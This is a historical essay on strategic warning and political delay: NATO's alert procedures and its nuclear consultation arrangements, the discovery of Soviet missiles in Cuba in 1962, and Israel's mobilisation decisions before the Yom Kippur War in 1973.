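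| Force attacking central Europe | Preparation time, 1978 | Time left after warning, 1978 | Preparation time, 1984 | Time left after warning, 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fronts, 40 to 44 divisions | About 4 days | 3 days or more | At least 5 to 6 days; more realistically 7 to 10 | 4 days or more |
| Three fronts, 50 to 60 divisions | About 8 days | 7 days or more | At least 8 to 9 days; more realistically 10 to 12 | 7 days or more |
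| Five fronts, 85 to 90 divisions | About two weeks | About 12 days | At least 15 days; more realistically up to three weeks | At least 13 days |

Both groups of estimators thought the Pact was extremely unlikely to attack straight from barracks, and most expected it to assemble at least three fronts first. In 1978 the head of US Army intelligence disagreed. He thought the Pact would most likely attack after four to eight days of preparation, because it valued surprise and would have its greatest advantage in numbers at that point.

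If the Council took eight days to act on SACEUR's recommendation, it could use up all the warning that the agencies promised before a three-front attack. The comparison is rough, because Brown and colleagues' script spread the evidence over a month, and governments might have moved faster if the same evidence had reached them in a week. The 1984 estimators regarded a sudden rush to war from a peacetime posture as a worst case. They thought it much more likely that both sides would raise their readiness over weeks or months of tension, during which the agencies would issue repeated warnings. Governments would then have more time to act, but also more occasions to decide that it was too early.

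The 1984 estimate was more candid than its predecessor about the officials who would receive the warning. It projected at least 13 days of warning before a five-front attack, provided they reacted promptly. The Pact could gain time by deception, it cautioned, particularly if officials waited for unambiguous proof before acting. The estimate expressed confidence that the agencies would recognise military preparations within a day or two, but predicted that they would agree only late, if at all, that the Pact meant to attack. It described the last step in the process as "a policy decision, not an intelligence one".

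The agencies also expected warning to come through many channels and in several versions. Colby's Alert Memorandum had fallen out of use in the early 1980s. The 1984 estimate describes informal memoranda and an "old boy network" as its replacement, and acknowledges that no single recognised document would convey the agencies' agreed view that war was likely. Grabo's rule that the policy-maker must know he has been warned would have been hard to satisfy even in Washington.

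Reaching a decision would have been harder still among the allies, who did not all see the same evidence. According to Aldrich, members kept their best intelligence, especially high-grade intercepted communications, from most of NATO in peacetime. They planned to release it on the eve of war, when headquarters staffs already struggling to prepare for an attack would have received a mass of unfamiliar material. A government might have hesitated over an American warning because it had seen less intelligence than the Americans had.

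Poor evidence could also reach senior levels quickly. In late 1968, a few months after the invasion of Czechoslovakia, a low-grade Dutch intelligence report from Warsaw predicted that Soviet forces would invade Romania on 22 November. It circulated at a high level in NATO and caused some panic. The invasion did not happen, and the alliance reviewed how it handled alerts.

### Was political delay the main weakness?

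In *Surprise Attack: NATO's Political Vulnerability* (1981), Richard Betts argued that NATO could expect some warning of an attack and that the greater danger was that its leaders would fail to use the time. They would have defensible reasons to delay. The evidence would be ambiguous, an alert might provoke the attack it was meant to prepare for, and diplomacy might still succeed. In an alliance, many governments would have to overcome these doubts at about the same time.

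The American estimates and the 1975 study are consistent with this argument but don't prove it. The estimators expected to give a few days to two weeks of warning, and the Council appeared slower than SACEUR. But the Pact never mobilised against NATO, so the governments never had to act on such a warning.

One reply to Betts is that commanders and member countries could do much to prepare before the Council agreed. SACEUR could order precautions under his delegated authority. Brown and colleagues expected a State of Military Vigilance within the first five days of the Pact's mobilisation and a recommendation for Simple Alert about two days later. They thought West Germany, France, the Low Countries and Britain were the most likely to act early. By about day 13, countries in central Europe would have begun many of the civil and military measures in a Reinforced Alert, although the Council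 had not declared one. Some members might still be uncommitted when the attack came, but most of the major countries' forces would be in an advanced state of readiness.

This is a strong argument against dating NATO's preparations from the Council's vote. An army that has recalled its men from leave, fuelled its vehicles and manned its headquarters is much readier than its formal alert level indicates. Brown and colleagues recognised that their measure of delay did not account for this.

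But some measures required several countries to act together. West Germany could call up its reservists, but it could not bring Dutch brigades across the border or give SACEUR command of Belgian ones. If countries began large troop movements at different times, they would risk the disorder the Standing Group had feared. The Soviets might also notice and react to the preparations of two or three members while the rest of the alliance was still unready. Betts's argument therefore applies most strongly to these joint measures, which were among the most important for a defence near the border.

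### Consultation on nuclear weapons

Governments also had reason to keep control of alerts because an alert might bring nuclear war closer. In 1954 senior officers were drafting a new NATO strategy that assumed the alliance would use nuclear weapons from the start of a war. According to *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a history of how the allies planned to decide on nuclear use, one draft said that a General Alert would carry full authority to use them. The officers removed every reference to that authority from the final document. If it had stayed in, members would have approved the use of nuclear weapons whenever they voted for a General Alert, the highest level.

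The decision to use nuclear weapons raised the same difficulty as other alert measures, but with more at stake. Giving every ally a veto might make the Soviet Union doubt that NATO would ever use the weapons, but if no ally had one, Washington could start a nuclear war on its allies' territory without asking them. In April 1954 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, promised the Council that his country would consult, but warned that in some circumstances there would be no time. In 1960 West Germany's most senior officer believed that SACEUR needed the Council's unanimous approval. Others thought that American commanders already had authority to use nuclear weapons if attacked, and they were partly right because Eisenhower had issued secret authorisations.

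In May 1962 NATO ministers meeting in Athens agreed on guidelines for three cases:

- **A Soviet nuclear attack.** The possibilities for consultation would be "extremely limited".
- **A large conventional attack.** The allies expected to consult.
- **A more ambiguous attack that conventional forces could not hold.** The Council would have to be consulted before anyone used nuclear weapons.

The ministers did not settle how the Council would reach its decision. Klaus Knorr, an American strategist, proposed in 1963 that a group of five members should decide by majority in wartime. His scheme would have let three countries without nuclear weapons outvote the United States and Britain on whether to use them, which neither was likely to accept. After retiring as SACEUR, Norstad suggested a group of the United States, Britain, France and West Germany, possibly with two other members in rotation.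 It too would decide by majority, but a member that lost the vote could withhold any nuclear forces it had not already committed to NATO.

Individual governments also made their own arrangements with Washington. The president and the British prime minister were to speak personally and decide together before American nuclear weapons were used from British bases. West Germany sought a right to be consulted about weapons fired from or at its territory. Its officials also wanted a quick decision, since a long debate would allow the fighting to spread deeper into their country, so they saw some advantage in leaving the final word to Washington. In the mid-1950s, some members of the Danish government had worried about having any say at all, because they feared that voters would press them to refuse if it were known that Denmark could influence the decision.

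The rules for American cruise missiles in Britain show how alerts and nuclear decisions overlapped. In the early 1980s, crews were supposed to drive the missiles away from their bases before firing them, which also made the missiles harder to destroy. NATO's alert procedures required commanders to consult the British government before dispersing them. SACEUR could order the dispersal on his own authority only if a nuclear attack appeared imminent. As with State Orange, governments had a right of consent except when there was no time to exercise it.

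*No Annihilation Without Representation* attributes the lack of an exact procedure to the allies' reluctance to expose their divisions. A vague promise to consult let each government tell its voters what they wanted to hear. In a war, the allies would have had to settle the disagreement in the same hours they were deciding whether to use the weapons.

### The case for keeping political consent

NATO's forces belonged to its member countries. The collective-defence clause of the North Atlantic Treaty left each country to take "such action as it deems necessary", so even after an attack no member had to send the troops it had promised. If SACEUR had ordered a Reinforced Alert over the objections of several governments, they could have told their commanders and railways to ignore him. Soviet leaders would then have seen the alliance publicly divided just before a possible attack. Waiting for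 consent took time, but it gave SACEUR some assurance that members would carry out his orders.

The need for consent also helped guard against error. SACEUR had good reason to fear unreadiness more than a false alarm, since he would have to fight with whatever forces he had. Ministers had to weigh the costs and risks of mobilising too, as Macmillan did when he refused to do so in 1962. Norstad, who had the military responsibility, did not contest his refusal. The report about Romania shows that an alarm could be worth rechecking even after it had reached senior people.

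The system already let commanders order many of the cheap and reversible measures themselves. The hard cases were mobilisation, civil controls and operational command, where a late decision could be disastrous and a premature one very costly. For these, the Standing Group's most useful proposal was its modest request that governments say in advance when they would lift their reservations. Governments could still have changed their minds, but a minister who had promised to release his country's railway wagons once Soviet divisions moved forward through Poland would have had to explain any delay to his allies.

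## A chain that worked: Cuba, October 1962

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, whose communist leader, Fidel Castro, had defeated an American-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs the year before. An American spy plane photographed the first missile sites on 14 October. President Kennedy learned of them two days later, chose a response on the 20th and announced it on the 22nd. Unlike SACEUR, he did not need the consent of other governments. But by the time the plane took its pictures, there had been something to photograph for about four weeks, and Kennedy's own advisers had caused part of the delay.

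### From the flight to the speech

| When | Who passed on what | Who received it | Time taken | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October | Major Richard Heyser photographed western Cuba from a U-2 | The National Photographic Interpretation Center | Film arrived the next morning | Interpreters began work |
| 15 October, shortly before 4 p.m. | The interpreters identified medium-range missiles | Senior officials, including McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser | About six hours from the film's arrival | Bundy decided to wait until morning |
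| 16 October, 8.45 a.m. | Bundy reported the finding | Kennedy | About 17 hours from the identification | Kennedy called his advisers together |
| 16 October, 11.45 a.m. | The advisers set out the first options | Kennedy | Three hours | More U-2 flights and further study |
| 20 October, 2.30 p.m. | Two working groups presented a blockade and an air strike | Kennedy, at the National Security Council | Four days | He chose the blockade and kept the air strike in reserve |
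| 22 October, 6 and 7 p.m. | Kennedy announced the blockade by letter and then in a speech | The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and then the public | Two days | American forces went to DEFCON 3 |

Heyser took 928 photographs in six minutes (Holland 2005, *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*). Eight cans of film reached the interpreters just before 10 a.m. on the 15th, according to *Cuban Missile Crisis* by NGA, the intelligence agency that later absorbed their centre. Bundy heard the news late that day and let the president sleep, according to the introduction to *Summary of Agreed Facts and Premises* (1962), a list of options that Kennedy's speechwriter, Sorensen, drew up on the 17th.

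Bundy's choice was reasonable. Nobody had yet reported a missile ready to fire, and a sudden night meeting at the White House might have attracted reporters. But Bundy was deciding on the president's behalf how urgent the warning was, as Haig did in 1973 when he left Nixon asleep. Kennedy lost only a night and still had most of a week to deliberate.

The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*, which condenses the official documents on the crisis, describes the deliberations day by day. At the first meeting Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, saw two options, a quick air strike or telling the allies and the Soviet Union that the missiles could lead to war. Kennedy insisted that the missiles had to go. By evening Rusk, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted that an air strike would destroy all the missiles, but the discussion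 still centred on military action.

On the 17th the group considered warning Castro and Khrushchev first and attacking only if they refused to remove the missiles. McNamara and Taylor objected that this would give the Soviets time to make the missiles operational. Others suggested diplomacy, or a blockade combined with a declaration of war. On the 18th the blockade gained support because the advisers expected allies to react badly to an air strike. That day the CIA reported that some mobile missiles were already operational, and that longer-range missiles at fixed sites would be ready in December. At five o'clock Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, told Kennedy that Soviet arms in Cuba were defensive, and Kennedy did not reveal that he knew about the missiles.

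On the 19th the advisers settled on the word "quarantine" because a blockade was an act of war under international law. They also split into two groups to write up the rival plans. When Kennedy chose the quarantine the next afternoon, Bundy, Taylor and the Joint Chiefs still preferred an air strike. Kennedy feared that either course would lead the Soviets to blockade Berlin. He ordered preparations for an air strike to be complete by the 21st or 22nd in case he needed one.

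The Joint Chiefs moved American forces to DEFCON 3 on the evening of the speech, and Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2 on 24 October, the day the quarantine began. In Europe, Norstad and Macmillan had agreed that a NATO alert was unnecessary. Soviet ships began turning back on the afternoon of the 24th, and on the 28th Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

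### McCone's suspicion

John McCone, the Director of Central Intelligence, had suspected since August that missiles were coming. His list of warnings, among the documents in CIA's *Prelude to Crisis*, begins on 10 August, when he told senior officials that unidentified Soviet cargoes might include medium-range missiles. He raised the possibility again on the 21st, and with Kennedy on the 22nd and 23rd. On 29 August a U-2 found eight sites for anti-aircraft missiles under construction. Most officials were not alarmed, since the Soviet Union had given the same weapon to other friendly states. McCone reportedly replied, "They're not putting them in to protect the cane cutters." He thought the anti-aircraft missiles were there to stop American aircraft from seeing the medium-range missiles that would follow.

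By then McCone was away to get married and then honeymoon on the French Riviera. He kept up the argument in cables to his deputy, General Marshall Carter. On 7 September he had a "hunch" that short-range missiles might arrive. By the 16th he was asking the agencies to study whether the Soviets could bring in medium-range missiles secretly, once Cuba's defences had stopped American overflights. Carter reported that Sherman Kent's Board of National Estimates thought there were better explanations for the anti-aircraft missiles.

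McCone was right that nuclear missiles were coming but partly wrong about why the anti-aircraft missiles were there. According to a Soviet general who took part in the operation, whose memoir Holland cites, the Soviets installed the anti-aircraft missiles to protect the nuclear missiles from air attack, and Khrushchev wrongly believed that camouflage would hide the sites from reconnaissance. Soviet commanders therefore had no permission to turn on the full air-defence system until late October.

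Officials also had reasons to discount McCone himself. He was a wealthy Republican and fierce anti-communist in a Democratic administration that blamed the CIA for the Bay of Pigs. In August he had suggested staging a provocation against the American base at Guantánamo Bay as a pretext for overthrowing Castro. His warning about Soviet missiles was correct, but officials were bound to suspect it because he was looking for a reason to invade.

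### The September estimate

The agencies' joint estimate, CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), is dated 19 September. Kent gives the same date in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), his defence of the estimate, but Jack Davis gives 14 September in a note he added to Kent's lecture outline.

The estimate concluded that the Soviet Union was strengthening Cuba's defences to deter an American invasion. It acknowledged that medium-range missiles in Cuba would give Moscow considerable military advantage, but judged that putting them there would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". It considered a submarine base more likely. The next day McCone cabled from France, asking the estimators to reconsider. He suggested that the Soviets might take an unexpected risk because a base in Cuba would give them something to trade in disputes elsewhere.

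The body of the estimate contained a warning that the agencies must examine the possibility of missiles carefully, even though deploying them would run counter to Soviet policy. The estimators left this out of the conclusions. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, found the omission when it reviewed the agencies' performance in February 1963, in a report reprinted in CIA's *The Aftermath*. An official who read only the conclusions would have missed the passage, which is the kind of buried phrase Grabo said did not count as a warning.

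Kent argued that the estimators had no direct evidence. An internal CIA review found eight reports from observers in Cuba that could be connected with the missiles. Kent thought only two or three of these should have "stopped the clock", and none of those had arrived by 19 September. McCone later said he had reviewed about 3,500 agent and refugee reports, so the eight made up fewer than one in 400. Refugees had been reporting missiles in Cuba for two years, and until late September every report the agencies could check had proved wrong.

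The estimators had no direct evidence, so they reasoned from Soviet caution in earlier crises. They judged correctly that the United States would not tolerate the missiles and assumed that Khrushchev knew this. Kent wrote that they had failed because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". CIA (1964), a research study, partly supports him. It calls the Soviet plan "radically defective" and tries to explain why Khrushchev had thought, at least until September, that Washington would very probably acquiesce.

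This explains the error but does not fully excuse it. An estimate of what an adversary will do has to allow for his misjudgements, and the estimators had no separate evidence of how Khrushchev saw American resolve. Kent's article describes many of the mental habits that lead analysts astray. Smith (2007) concludes in *The Perils of Analysis* that knowing about such traps is not enough to avoid them.

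Kent's explanation of why nobody revised the estimate is more troubling. He thought the reports arriving before 14 October would at most have justified softening "highly unlikely" and adding a sentence or two about a possible danger, and he doubted that this would have moved senior officials to urgent action. But they only needed to send an aircraft to look, not take urgent action against Cuba.

### The gap in photography

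Until September, U-2s flew over Cuba twice a month. On 30 August, a U-2 on another mission strayed over Soviet territory, and about ten days later China shot down another, flown by a Taiwan-based pilot. At ten in the morning on 10 September, Bundy gave the committee that planned the flights half an hour to answer three questions: how important it was to fly over Cuban soil, how much would be lost by photographing from offshore, and whether anyone planning the missions wanted to provoke an incident. He withdrew approval for the next flight before three o'clock that afternoon.

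They met at 5.45 p.m. in Bundy's office. Rusk feared that losing a U-2 over Cuba would set off condemnation abroad and demands at home for an invasion. It might also weaken the undisputed American claim to fly in international airspace round the island. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, wanted to keep flying. Carter, standing in for McCone, accepted Rusk's compromise of replacing one long flight with four shorter ones, two offshore and two passing briefly over central and eastern Cuba. President Kennedy approved the schedule the next day.

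None of the four flights covered western Cuba, where the first missile sites were about to appear. Completing all four took far longer than a single flight would have, because the CIA launched a U-2 only when forecasters expected cloud over less than a quarter of the target area, and Cuba was under heavy cloud for most of September. An extra flight on 17 September brought back nothing usable, and the four approved missions flew on 26 and 29 September and 5 and 7 October. Recognisable missile equipment had reached the San Cristóbal area, west of Havana, on 17 or 18 September. When Heyser flew over, nobody had photographed the area for 45 days.

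Officials needed less evidence of missiles to justify a reconnaissance flight than to justify acting against Cuba. In October an Air Force colonel put the chance of losing a U-2 over the island at one in six, though the figure probably referred to a long flight. Let *L* be the harm of losing the aircraft and *V* the value of finding the missiles a few weeks earlier. If a flight were certain to find any missiles that were there, it would be worth making when *pV* > *L*/6, where *p* is the probability of missiles. At 7%, Kent's figure for "almost certainly not", *V* need only be about two and a half times *L*. Officials could therefore have believed the September estimate and still ordered the flight. Grabo thought that the agencies' opinion about missiles should not have mattered much, but that collecting the evidence to settle the question was imperative.

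Reports from observers in Cuba eventually gave analysts a target. An agent wrote of secret work near San Cristóbal that he believed involved missiles. A second observer had seen a convoy in Havana on 12 September carrying long canvas-covered objects, which he matched to photographs of a Soviet medium-range missile. A third saw a convoy heading towards San Cristóbal on 17 September. His report reached Washington ten days later, and between 1 and 3 October CIA analysts marked the area for photography. They asked a colonel in the Pentagon's new intelligence agency to press for the flight because they feared officials would distrust a request from the CIA.

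Kennedy learned little of this. Earlier in the year McCone had told his analysts to check reports of missiles against photographs, and they took this as a ban on publishing anything the photographs did not confirm. After the White House restricted the flights, the photographs could not confirm reports from western Cuba, so the analysts left those reports out of even the president's daily intelligence summary. Kennedy had also asked for tight control of information about offensive weapons. On 11 October McCone showed him photographs of a ship bound for Havana with crates that probably held Soviet bombers. Kennedy asked him to withhold such information until after the congressional elections in November. McCone replied that this was extremely dangerous, and they agreed to restrict it to the president's advisers.

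McCone had returned on 24 September and discovered how little the aircraft had covered. On 4 October he took a map of the missing areas to the Special Group, the committee under Robert Kennedy that supervised covert operations against Cuba. The members argued over whether they had restricted the flights at all. They had never issued a written order. The CIA had stopped proposing flights over the west because officials had made clear that they would refuse, and Bundy could later say that the president had approved every flight requested. On 5 October McCone told Bundy that Soviet missiles in Cuba were probable, not just possible. Bundy thought the Soviets would not go that far. Four days later the group recommended a single flight over western Cuba, and Kennedy approved it promptly.

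### The five questions, before and after 14 October

| Question | McCone's suspicion, August to early October | The photographs, from 15 October |
|---|---|---|
| Is the recipient named? | Partly: McCone told Kennedy in August, but sent his September cables to Carter | Yes: Kennedy |
| Can he be reached? | Yes, but analysts kept the most important agent reports out of his summary | Yes, although Bundy waited overnight |
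| Can he order a response? | Yes: he could have ordered a flight over the west | Yes |
| Must he decide? | In practice no: the CIA did not ask for flights it expected officials to refuse | Yes: he had promised in public to act |
| Are measures ready? | Yes: the aircraft had been flying twice a month | Partly: the military had begun planning, but advisers worked out the quarantine during the week |

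The arrangement was weakest at the fourth question, where a decision with serious consequences looked like a change to a flight schedule. Nobody gave Kennedy a clear choice in September between risking a U-2 and remaining ignorant about half the island. The advisory board also found that apparently nobody had told the Special Group how much its four-flight plan would delay the photographs.

### Why the photographs changed the response

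Direct access cannot be the main reason the chain worked. McCone had met Kennedy at least twice in August and saw him again on 26 September. Bundy, who brought Kennedy the news on 16 October, had cancelled the September flight and dismissed McCone's warning on 5 October. Access saved time once the evidence existed, but the same people had been in touch for weeks without agreeing that there was a danger.

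The photographs ended that disagreement. An *American Heritage* article on the spy planes argues that Kennedy could risk a blockade because he was certain that the missiles were there. But Smithsonian Magazine's *The Photographs That Prevented World War III* reports that he asked repeatedly where the nuclear warheads were and that the CIA never gave him a definite answer. American analysts thought the warheads were probably near the port of Mariel, but they were wrong. The photographs also couldn't show what Khrushchev would do if American ships stopped his. Kennedy had the proof he most needed to decide whether to respond, but he had to choose a response without knowing how dangerous it was.

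Kennedy's own public statements made it hard for him to do nothing. On 4 September he had announced the discovery of the anti-aircraft missiles and said that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviets brought in offensive weapons. At a press conference on the 13th he promised that if Cuba acquired the capacity for offensive action against the United States, "the United States would act", as quoted in JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis September 1962*. He was answering Republican critics, and most of his advisers did not expect him to have to keep the promise. The statements turned the custom that presidents respond to threats into a commitment that his opponents could hold him to three weeks before an election. That commitment left open whether to bomb, blockade or negotiate, and it could have pushed him into a hasty attack.

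Secrecy reduced that risk. Kennedy kept to his public schedule and spent most of the 17th campaigning in Connecticut (Naftali, Zelikow and May, *Thursday, October 18, 1962*, 2001). His advisers could change their minds because neither newspapers nor Congress were demanding an answer. On the first day they had mostly discussed military strikes. Over the next four days they considered how the allies would react, what international law allowed and what might survive an air strike. If the news had leaked on the 16th, bombing would have been the most developed of Kennedy's options.

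The photographs were necessary, since everything else except the secrecy had been in place in September. Kennedy's public promise best explains why he never seriously considered leaving the missiles alone, and the days of secrecy best explain why he did not start by bombing them. These conclusions rest on a single case in which the factors reinforced one another. The photographs might have been enough to make him act even without the promise, because any president would have found Soviet missiles so close to Florida hard to accept.

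### Late detection or strategic warning?

One objection is that Cuba belongs among the failures of warning. The advisory board called it a "near-total intelligence surprise". On this view, the agencies discovered the missiles only after they had arrived, and the president then responded skilfully.

This is largely correct as a description of the deployment. Strategic warning in the spring or early summer might have let Kennedy threaten consequences before the ships sailed. By the time Kennedy made his promises in September, Khrushchev had long since decided to send the missiles and would have had to reverse that decision to heed them. The skilful crisis management also included a concession, the removal of US missiles from Turkey.

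The photographs came too late to prevent the deployment but early enough to interrupt it. CIA analysts concluded in November that the Soviets had planned to send about 72 missiles to the nine sites they had found. Moscow acknowledged delivering 42, all of medium range. The analysts had no evidence that any of the longer-range missiles had arrived by 22 October, and five of the seven ships known to be able to carry missiles turned back after Kennedy's speech. The photographs also came before anyone had fired a missile, so Kennedy had time to choose and carry out a countermeasure against the worst possibility, a nuclear attack from Cuba. They therefore counted as strategic warning of such an attack, though with little time to spare.

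How much the delay in finding the missiles mattered is disputed. Raymond Garthoff, a historian of the crisis, argues that finding them a week or two earlier in October would not have changed Kennedy's situation. McCone told Kennedy in 1963 that the delay had not been critical, because photographs taken before about 17 October would not have been enough to win allied support. McCone's claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that the photographs of 14 October persuaded Kennedy's advisers within a day. Holland believes McCone was helping the administration conceal its embarrassment over the flights.

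Holland asks instead what would have happened if the missiles had been found a week to ten days later. The CIA would have reported them and declared some ready to fire at almost the same time. On 27 October McCone told Kennedy's advisers that five of the six medium-range sites appeared fully operational. With the election also close, Kennedy would have had fewer days for quiet discussion and faced a stronger case for bombing at once. Such a delay was quite possible, since the flight approved on 9 October had already waited five days for better weather and for its Air Force pilot to learn to fly the CIA's more powerful version of the U-2.

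## Deciding under warning: Israel, October 1973

In the first days of October 1973, aerial photographs showed Israeli leaders that Egyptian forces were massed on the Suez Canal. The photographs did not show whether Egypt would attack, whereas those taken of Cuba in 1962 had ended the American argument about whether there were missiles there. The Israeli leaders had to decide whether to call up the reserves. Golda Meir, the prime minister, ordered a large call-up at about 9.25 a.m. on 6 October, and Egypt and Syria attacked at about 2 p.m. Israel won the war but lost 2,656 people. The war's last days led to the American alert of 24–25 October.

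Two agencies supplied warnings, mainly to Prime Minister Golda Meir, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan and General David Elazar, the army's chief of staff. Military intelligence, headed by General Eli Zeira, wrote Israel's only national estimate of the likelihood of war. The Mossad, the foreign intelligence agency headed by Zvi Zamir, ran spies and passed on their reports. Elazar put the regular forces on alert himself, but he took the question of a large call-up of reservists to Dayan and Meir.

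### An army that needed notice

Rabinovich writes in *Golda's meltdown* that reservists made up two-thirds of the Israeli army. Until they arrived, a small regular force had to hold the Sinai desert and the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured from Egypt and Syria in 1967. Dayan said afterwards that the army had thought 300 tanks in Sinai and 180 on the Golan would be enough. The Egyptian and Syrian armies consisted mainly of full-time soldiers, so they could attack from their positions at the front while most Israeli soldiers were still at home.

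Ministers had heard for years that the army would have at least 48 hours to call up the reserves before a war. Much of this confidence rested on secret listening devices in Egypt. Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* cites a description of them as battery-powered taps on telephone and cable lines outside Cairo, which could also pick up conversations in the rooms with the telephones. The batteries did not last long, and replacing them would have required a commando raid. Only Zeira could order the devices' use.

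### The belief that Egypt would wait

Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range aircraft, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Shai (2020) argues in *Golda Meir* that Meir, who had no military training, asked the questions that exposed the weakness of Israel's arrangements for deterrence and early warning.

In November 1972 Mossad sources reported that President Sadat of Egypt had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. Israel State Archives' *December 1972* describes a meeting on 1 December at which Zeira put the chance of an Egyptian attempt to cross the canal at "close to zero". Two days later several ministers objected to judging the danger by what would be logical for Egypt. Meir told them, "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might." In another warning against counting on Arab governments to act logically,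 quoted in the Jerusalem Post, she said that once a war broke out it would not matter whether it had made sense. Sadat put off the plan, so Zeira's estimate proved correct.

Fears of war returned in the spring of 1973. Israel called up some of its reserves and took other expensive precautions. In May the Egyptian army held a large exercise. Israel used the listening devices to confirm that it was only an exercise, and no attack came.

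Many Israelis later believed that these precautions had deterred Egypt. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* disputes this, arguing that Egypt and Syria were not about to attack that spring, which would make the alert a false alarm. The alert also strengthened Zeira's position, because the devices had worked and the build-up had not led to an attack. He later told the Agranat Commission, the official inquiry into the war, that Egypt had massed troops in 1971, 1972 and May 1973, and that an officer seeing this for the fourth time takes it as a drill. The earlier build-ups did make troop movements weaker evidence of war, but they were a poor reason to discount other kinds of signs.

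### 1 to 5 October

In late September King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to Israel and told Meir that Syrian forces were in position to attack. An Israeli officer listening from the next room understood him to say that Egypt would join them, though an official who sat beside Meir later denied that Hussein had warned of an imminent joint attack. Meir telephoned Dayan, who checked with intelligence and called back ten minutes later. In Rabinovich's reconstruction, intelligence had apparently told Dayan that the king's remarks contained nothing new. Meir left for Europe the next day as planned.

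On Monday 1 October the Egyptian army began another exercise, this time as cover for a real attack. Ginsburg, in *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*, reports that Ashraf Marwan, the Mossad's best source in Egypt, warned of war that day. At about the same time, military intelligence received a report of an Egyptian plan to cross the canal. According to Israel National News, Zeira testified that this report did not go to Elazar because it seemed illogical, though a similar one did two days later. Colonel Menachem Digli, in charge of intelligence collection, was asking Zeira two or three times a day to switch on the listening devices. Zeira refused because he feared that the Egyptians would discover them and was sure that there would be no war.

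On Wednesday 3 October Dayan brought his worries about Syria to Meir. Zeira was ill, so his deputy, General Aryeh Shalev, told the meeting that the Syrians could attack without further warning, but that the Egyptians did not think they were ready and Syria would therefore stay out too. Meir asked whether Egypt might create a diversion to let the Syrians attack, and whether to reinforce the Golan. Elazar replied that reinforcing it would mean either weakening the Egyptian front or keeping reservists mobilised for a long time. He agreed with Shalev that there was no concrete danger in the near future. Meir thanked Shalev for calming her, and nobody put the matter on the agenda for the next day's cabinet.

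That Thursday the General Staff discussed discipline and the dress code. Marwan asked the Mossad for a meeting with Zamir. In Washington, American agencies told the Watch Committee's weekly meeting that war was unlikely, relying largely on the Israeli assessment. The next day an American official assured the Israeli embassy that American intelligence agreed with Israel's. Each government could find the other's view reassuring, although much of their agreement came from one source, Zeira's directorate.

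During the night the Soviet Union sent aircraft to Cairo and Damascus to evacuate the families of its advisers. Zeira admitted on Friday morning that he found this the most serious sign so far. Israel National News reports that he told the General Staff he did not know why eleven Soviet transport planes had come. Even so, according to the minutes quoted by Gross in *‘Odds of war lower than low’*, he put the odds of a coordinated attack at "lower than low". When Dayan asked whether there was anything unusual in the chatter on the Egyptian lines, Zeira answered, "Totally quiet."

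A written assessment from military intelligence listed many signs that the Egyptian and Syrian armies were ready to attack, but concluded that Egypt probably did not intend to. By this time, five of the six senior analysts covering the two countries in the intelligence research division thought war was certain or highly likely, though none of the officials and commanders who relied on them knew this.

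Elazar was uneasy enough to put the regular forces on their highest alert and reinforce the front lines, but he did not call up the reserves, as his deputy, General Israel Tal, wanted. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War* reports Tal's argument that if he was wrong, they would have wasted money and spoiled people's holidays, but if Elazar was wrong, they would face disaster. The threshold for action depends on this comparison of harms. If Zeira's "lower than low" meant a 2% chance of war, Tal's advice made sense only if a timely call-up would avert at least 49 times the harm that a needless one would do. This was plausible with thousands of lives at stake, but a commander who fully believed Zeira could have disagreed.

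At 11.30 the generals briefed the ministers who were in Tel Aviv. Meir pointed out that Arab newspapers were falsely reporting Israeli troop concentrations, as they had before the 1967 war, and said, "Maybe this should tell us something." Elazar expected further signs to give at least 12 to 24 hours' warning. Ministers had been promised 48 hours, so even if he was right, the regular army would have had to hold the front alone for some time. Dayan opposed mobilisation because the world could see it as an act of war. The next day was Yom Kippur, when Israel comes to a standstill, so the ministers authorised Meir and Dayan to order mobilisation without calling the cabinet together.

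### The morning of 6 October

Zamir met Marwan in London at about ten on Friday night, Israeli time. Marwan was the son-in-law of Egypt's previous president and a close adviser to Sadat. According to Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*, Meir's military secretary woke her at 3.50 a.m. with the news that Egypt and Syria would attack that evening. Rabinovich puts the call at 4.30. Zamir later complained that the secretary had held back a message from him for ten hours. That must have been an earlier message, because even by Rabinovich's account Meir heard the news less than seven hours after the London meeting began.

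Zamir's full report, translated in the Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*, gave the Egyptian plan in detail. The attack would come "towards evening" on both fronts. Egyptian troops would bridge the canal and seize a strip about ten kilometres deep. Egypt had already moved warships and airliners to Libya, as the plan required. Marwan put the chance of war that day at 99%, rather than 100%, because Sadat might change his mind. He thought Israel might prevent the attack by broadcasting what it knew, and Zamir suggested that the government consider this. The government did not publish the plan, though it sent messages to Egypt through the Americans.

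By 7.15 Elazar was assuming that the attack would start at 6 p.m., according to his diary, as reported in Joffre's *Chief of Staff's diary details dramatic discussions before Yom Kippur War*. Marwan's "towards evening" had become an exact hour, four hours later than the attack actually began. Elazar had already recommended full mobilisation and a pre-emptive air strike at about five o'clock. Dayan refused both, and they took the disagreement to Meir at 8.05.

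Ynetnews' *Morning of Yom Kippur War* gives extracts from the minutes, and Rabinovich supplies the compromise.

| Proposal | Reservists | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Dayan | 50,000 to 60,000: the air force's reserves, one armoured division for the Golan and one for Sinai | A full call-up before any shot would make Israel look like the aggressor; more could follow during the night |
| Elazar, first figure | 200,000 | Foreign governments would react much the same to 70,000, and the Arabs might see that they had lost surprise |
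| Elazar, compromise | 100,000 to 120,000 | A start on the fighting units, short of a total call-up |

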